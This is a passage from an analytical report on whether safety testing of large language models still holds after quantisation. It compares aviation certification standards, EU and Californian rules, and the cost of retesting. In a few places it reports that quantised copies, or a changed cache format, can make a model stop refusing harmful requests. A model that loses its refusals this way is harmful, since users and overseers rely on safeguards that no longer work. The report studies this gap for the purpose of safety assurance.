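*Kimi K3 W4AFP8* describes the opposite conversion, applied to Kimi K3, a 2026 model that Moonshot AI ships in MXFP4. The converted copy has 4-bit integer weights, and 128 weights share a scale instead of 32. It also fixes the scale of its 8-bit activations in advance, which relies on the kind of range assumption that failed on Ariane 5. The copy's maker ran four benchmarks in full and found every score within two standard errors of the published one. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a score near 80%, two standard errors are about 2.5 percentage points, so this check could miss a small loss of ability, and it isn't designed to detect whether the copy refuses less often.

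Publishers of quantised models sometimes copy the parent model's safety claims. *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ*, the page for a quantised copy of Llama, repeats Meta's description of the original, including the statement that training aligned the models with human preferences for helpfulness and safety. A reader could easily take that statement as a finding about the quantised copy.

### Aviation: exact or approximate replication

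Aviation authorities have thought about this problem in more detail than AI developers, though their rules for machine learning are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a 283-page concept paper with guidance on machine-learning applications that assist or work with people. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a standard called both ED-324 and ARP6983.

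According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main aim for the implementation stage is *semantics preservation*, which means that the model on the aircraft's hardware must behave as the trained model did. The paper gives quantisation as an example of a change that deployment software can make while running a model, and warns that such software reveals little about its internal calculations.

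ED-324 therefore puts a precise written description of the model between training and implementation. Valot and colleagues explain that if the implementation preserves the meaning of that description, engineers don't have to repeat the earlier verification. They add that the objectives are open to interpretation, and describe three ways to satisfy them:

1. Engineers repeat every verification step on the final device. They need the test data with correct answers, but they don't need any argument that the two versions are similar.
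2. Engineers reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly, so that every output matches bit for bit. They have to specify every operation, its order and its rounding. Valot and colleagues call this highly costly, and the work applies to only one version of the training software.
3. Engineers allow a small difference between the two versions, as long as it fits within the trained model's margin.

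Quantising a floating-point model after training changes some of its outputs, so the quantised version cannot replicate the original exactly. Exact replication is possible if the developer treats the quantised model as the trained one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Engineers would then only need to reproduce that model's arithmetic, which is easier in integers.

A practical advantage of approximate replication is that engineers can test it on inputs for which nobody knows the correct answer, because they only compare one model with another. The 32-bit floating-point version of Valot and colleagues' weight-estimating network, compiled for an embedded processor, differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007, far inside the margin of 0.008. A 16-bit integer version differed by 0.0004 and passed, while a version in BF16, which also uses 16 bits, differed by 0.02 and failed.

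Their second network calculates the loads on an aircraft and has a margin of 0.015. The results list BF16 and 14-bit integers as failures, but the largest difference reported for each is 0.01, which is within the margin. The figures may have been truncated to one significant digit, but as printed they don't show that either format failed.

According to Valot and colleagues, EASA's concept paper requires this check only on the test set, which they think may be insufficient. Besides a sound proof, they suggest a statistical limit on how often the difference exceeds the margin. If the difference stays within the margin on 4,288 independent, representative samples, engineers can be 95% confident that it exceeds the margin on fewer than about one input in 1,400. In a device that makes ten estimates a second, that could still happen about once every two and a half minutes.

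The first issue of the draft standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. It excludes functions whose failure could have the most serious consequences. A later issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, so the first would not cover a chatbot trained that way.

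Neither the standard nor the regulation was final by the most recent accounts. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month. EASA proposed its first AI regulation in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September the agency had yet to publish its responses to comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the concept paper's third issue for consultation, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

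### Europe and California: similar and modified models

Rules for general-purpose models don't contain an equivalent of semantics preservation. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

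- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference, for instance in the model's safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The conditions don't depend on how the developer made the new model, so a quantised version could qualify. It would usually pass the benchmark condition, because quantisation rarely makes a model more capable. The exemption is reasonable for a risk that depends on ability, because if the original model couldn't help with a weapon, a slightly weaker copy probably can't either.

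The benchmark condition gives less protection if the parent model was capable of causing harm and the developer relied on refusals to prevent it. The third condition should cover lost refusals, but a developer that hasn't tested the quantised version may not know that it has lost any. Published examples of quantised models losing refusals make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the loss.

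The code's obligations rarely apply to people who quantise someone else's model. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission suggests that a person who modifies a model should take on its provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Rounding a finished model's weights uses a tiny fraction of that.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act doesn't mention quantisation or define a substantial modification, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modified model needs a new report.

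A large developer could therefore decide that a 4-bit version is the same model and publish nothing new about it, if its framework supports that decision. The duty doesn't apply to a hosting company that only converts a downloaded model, because it hasn't trained one. This paragraph relies on the 2025 texts of the European and Californian rules, which may have been amended since.

### Retesting the shipped version

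Retesting is the default in traditional avionics. A test on the final device covers the rounded weights, the conversion software and the chip's arithmetic together, whereas a certificate has to account for each of them. Testing also doesn't rely on mathematics that might fail on a large model.

OpenAI gives another reason in the gpt-oss card, arguing that tests of a downloadable model should reflect the ways other people can modify it. OpenAI applied this principle to malicious fine-tuning but doesn't discuss quantisation by users, which is also common and usually well-intentioned. Meta argues that the original developer is in the best position to quantise a model because it has the training data, the computing power and the full set of evaluations. Meta says that Llama often lost accuracy when users quantised it themselves.

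The main objection to testing every quantised copy is the amount of work. For one part of its cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI gave gpt-oss more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each 16 times, making over 1,600 attempts. Repeating this for all 54 quantised copies would take more than 86,000 attempts. Outside specialists also tested the model by hand for biological risks, and more of their time is harder to get than more computing power. Other work is needed only once. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set a human baseline for one laboratory test and 12 for another, and those baselines remain valid for every version.

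Refusal tests cost much less than expert testing. Kadadekar's whole comparison of quantised models needed about 24,000 replies to safety prompts, which language models graded. The quantised models were small, so the same tests would cost more on one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. Cost is still a weak reason for a large developer to skip refusal tests on the few quantised versions it releases itself, but it is a stronger reason not to repeat weeks of expert testing for every copy that users upload.

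Valot and colleagues' doubt about test sets suggests a second objection, that a test covers few of the inputs a model will meet. The parent's evaluations have the same limit. A developer who skips the retest still depends on a limited set of tests, and must also assume that the quantised model would have given similar results. The objection is a good reason to add a proof or a much larger comparison between the two versions, where either is feasible.

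The number of variants is a more serious difficulty, because some depend on settings that no developer controls. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, changing only the cache format made a model stop refusing some requests. A developer that tests the exact weights it ships may therefore still not have tested the combination of weights, cache format and software that a particular user runs.
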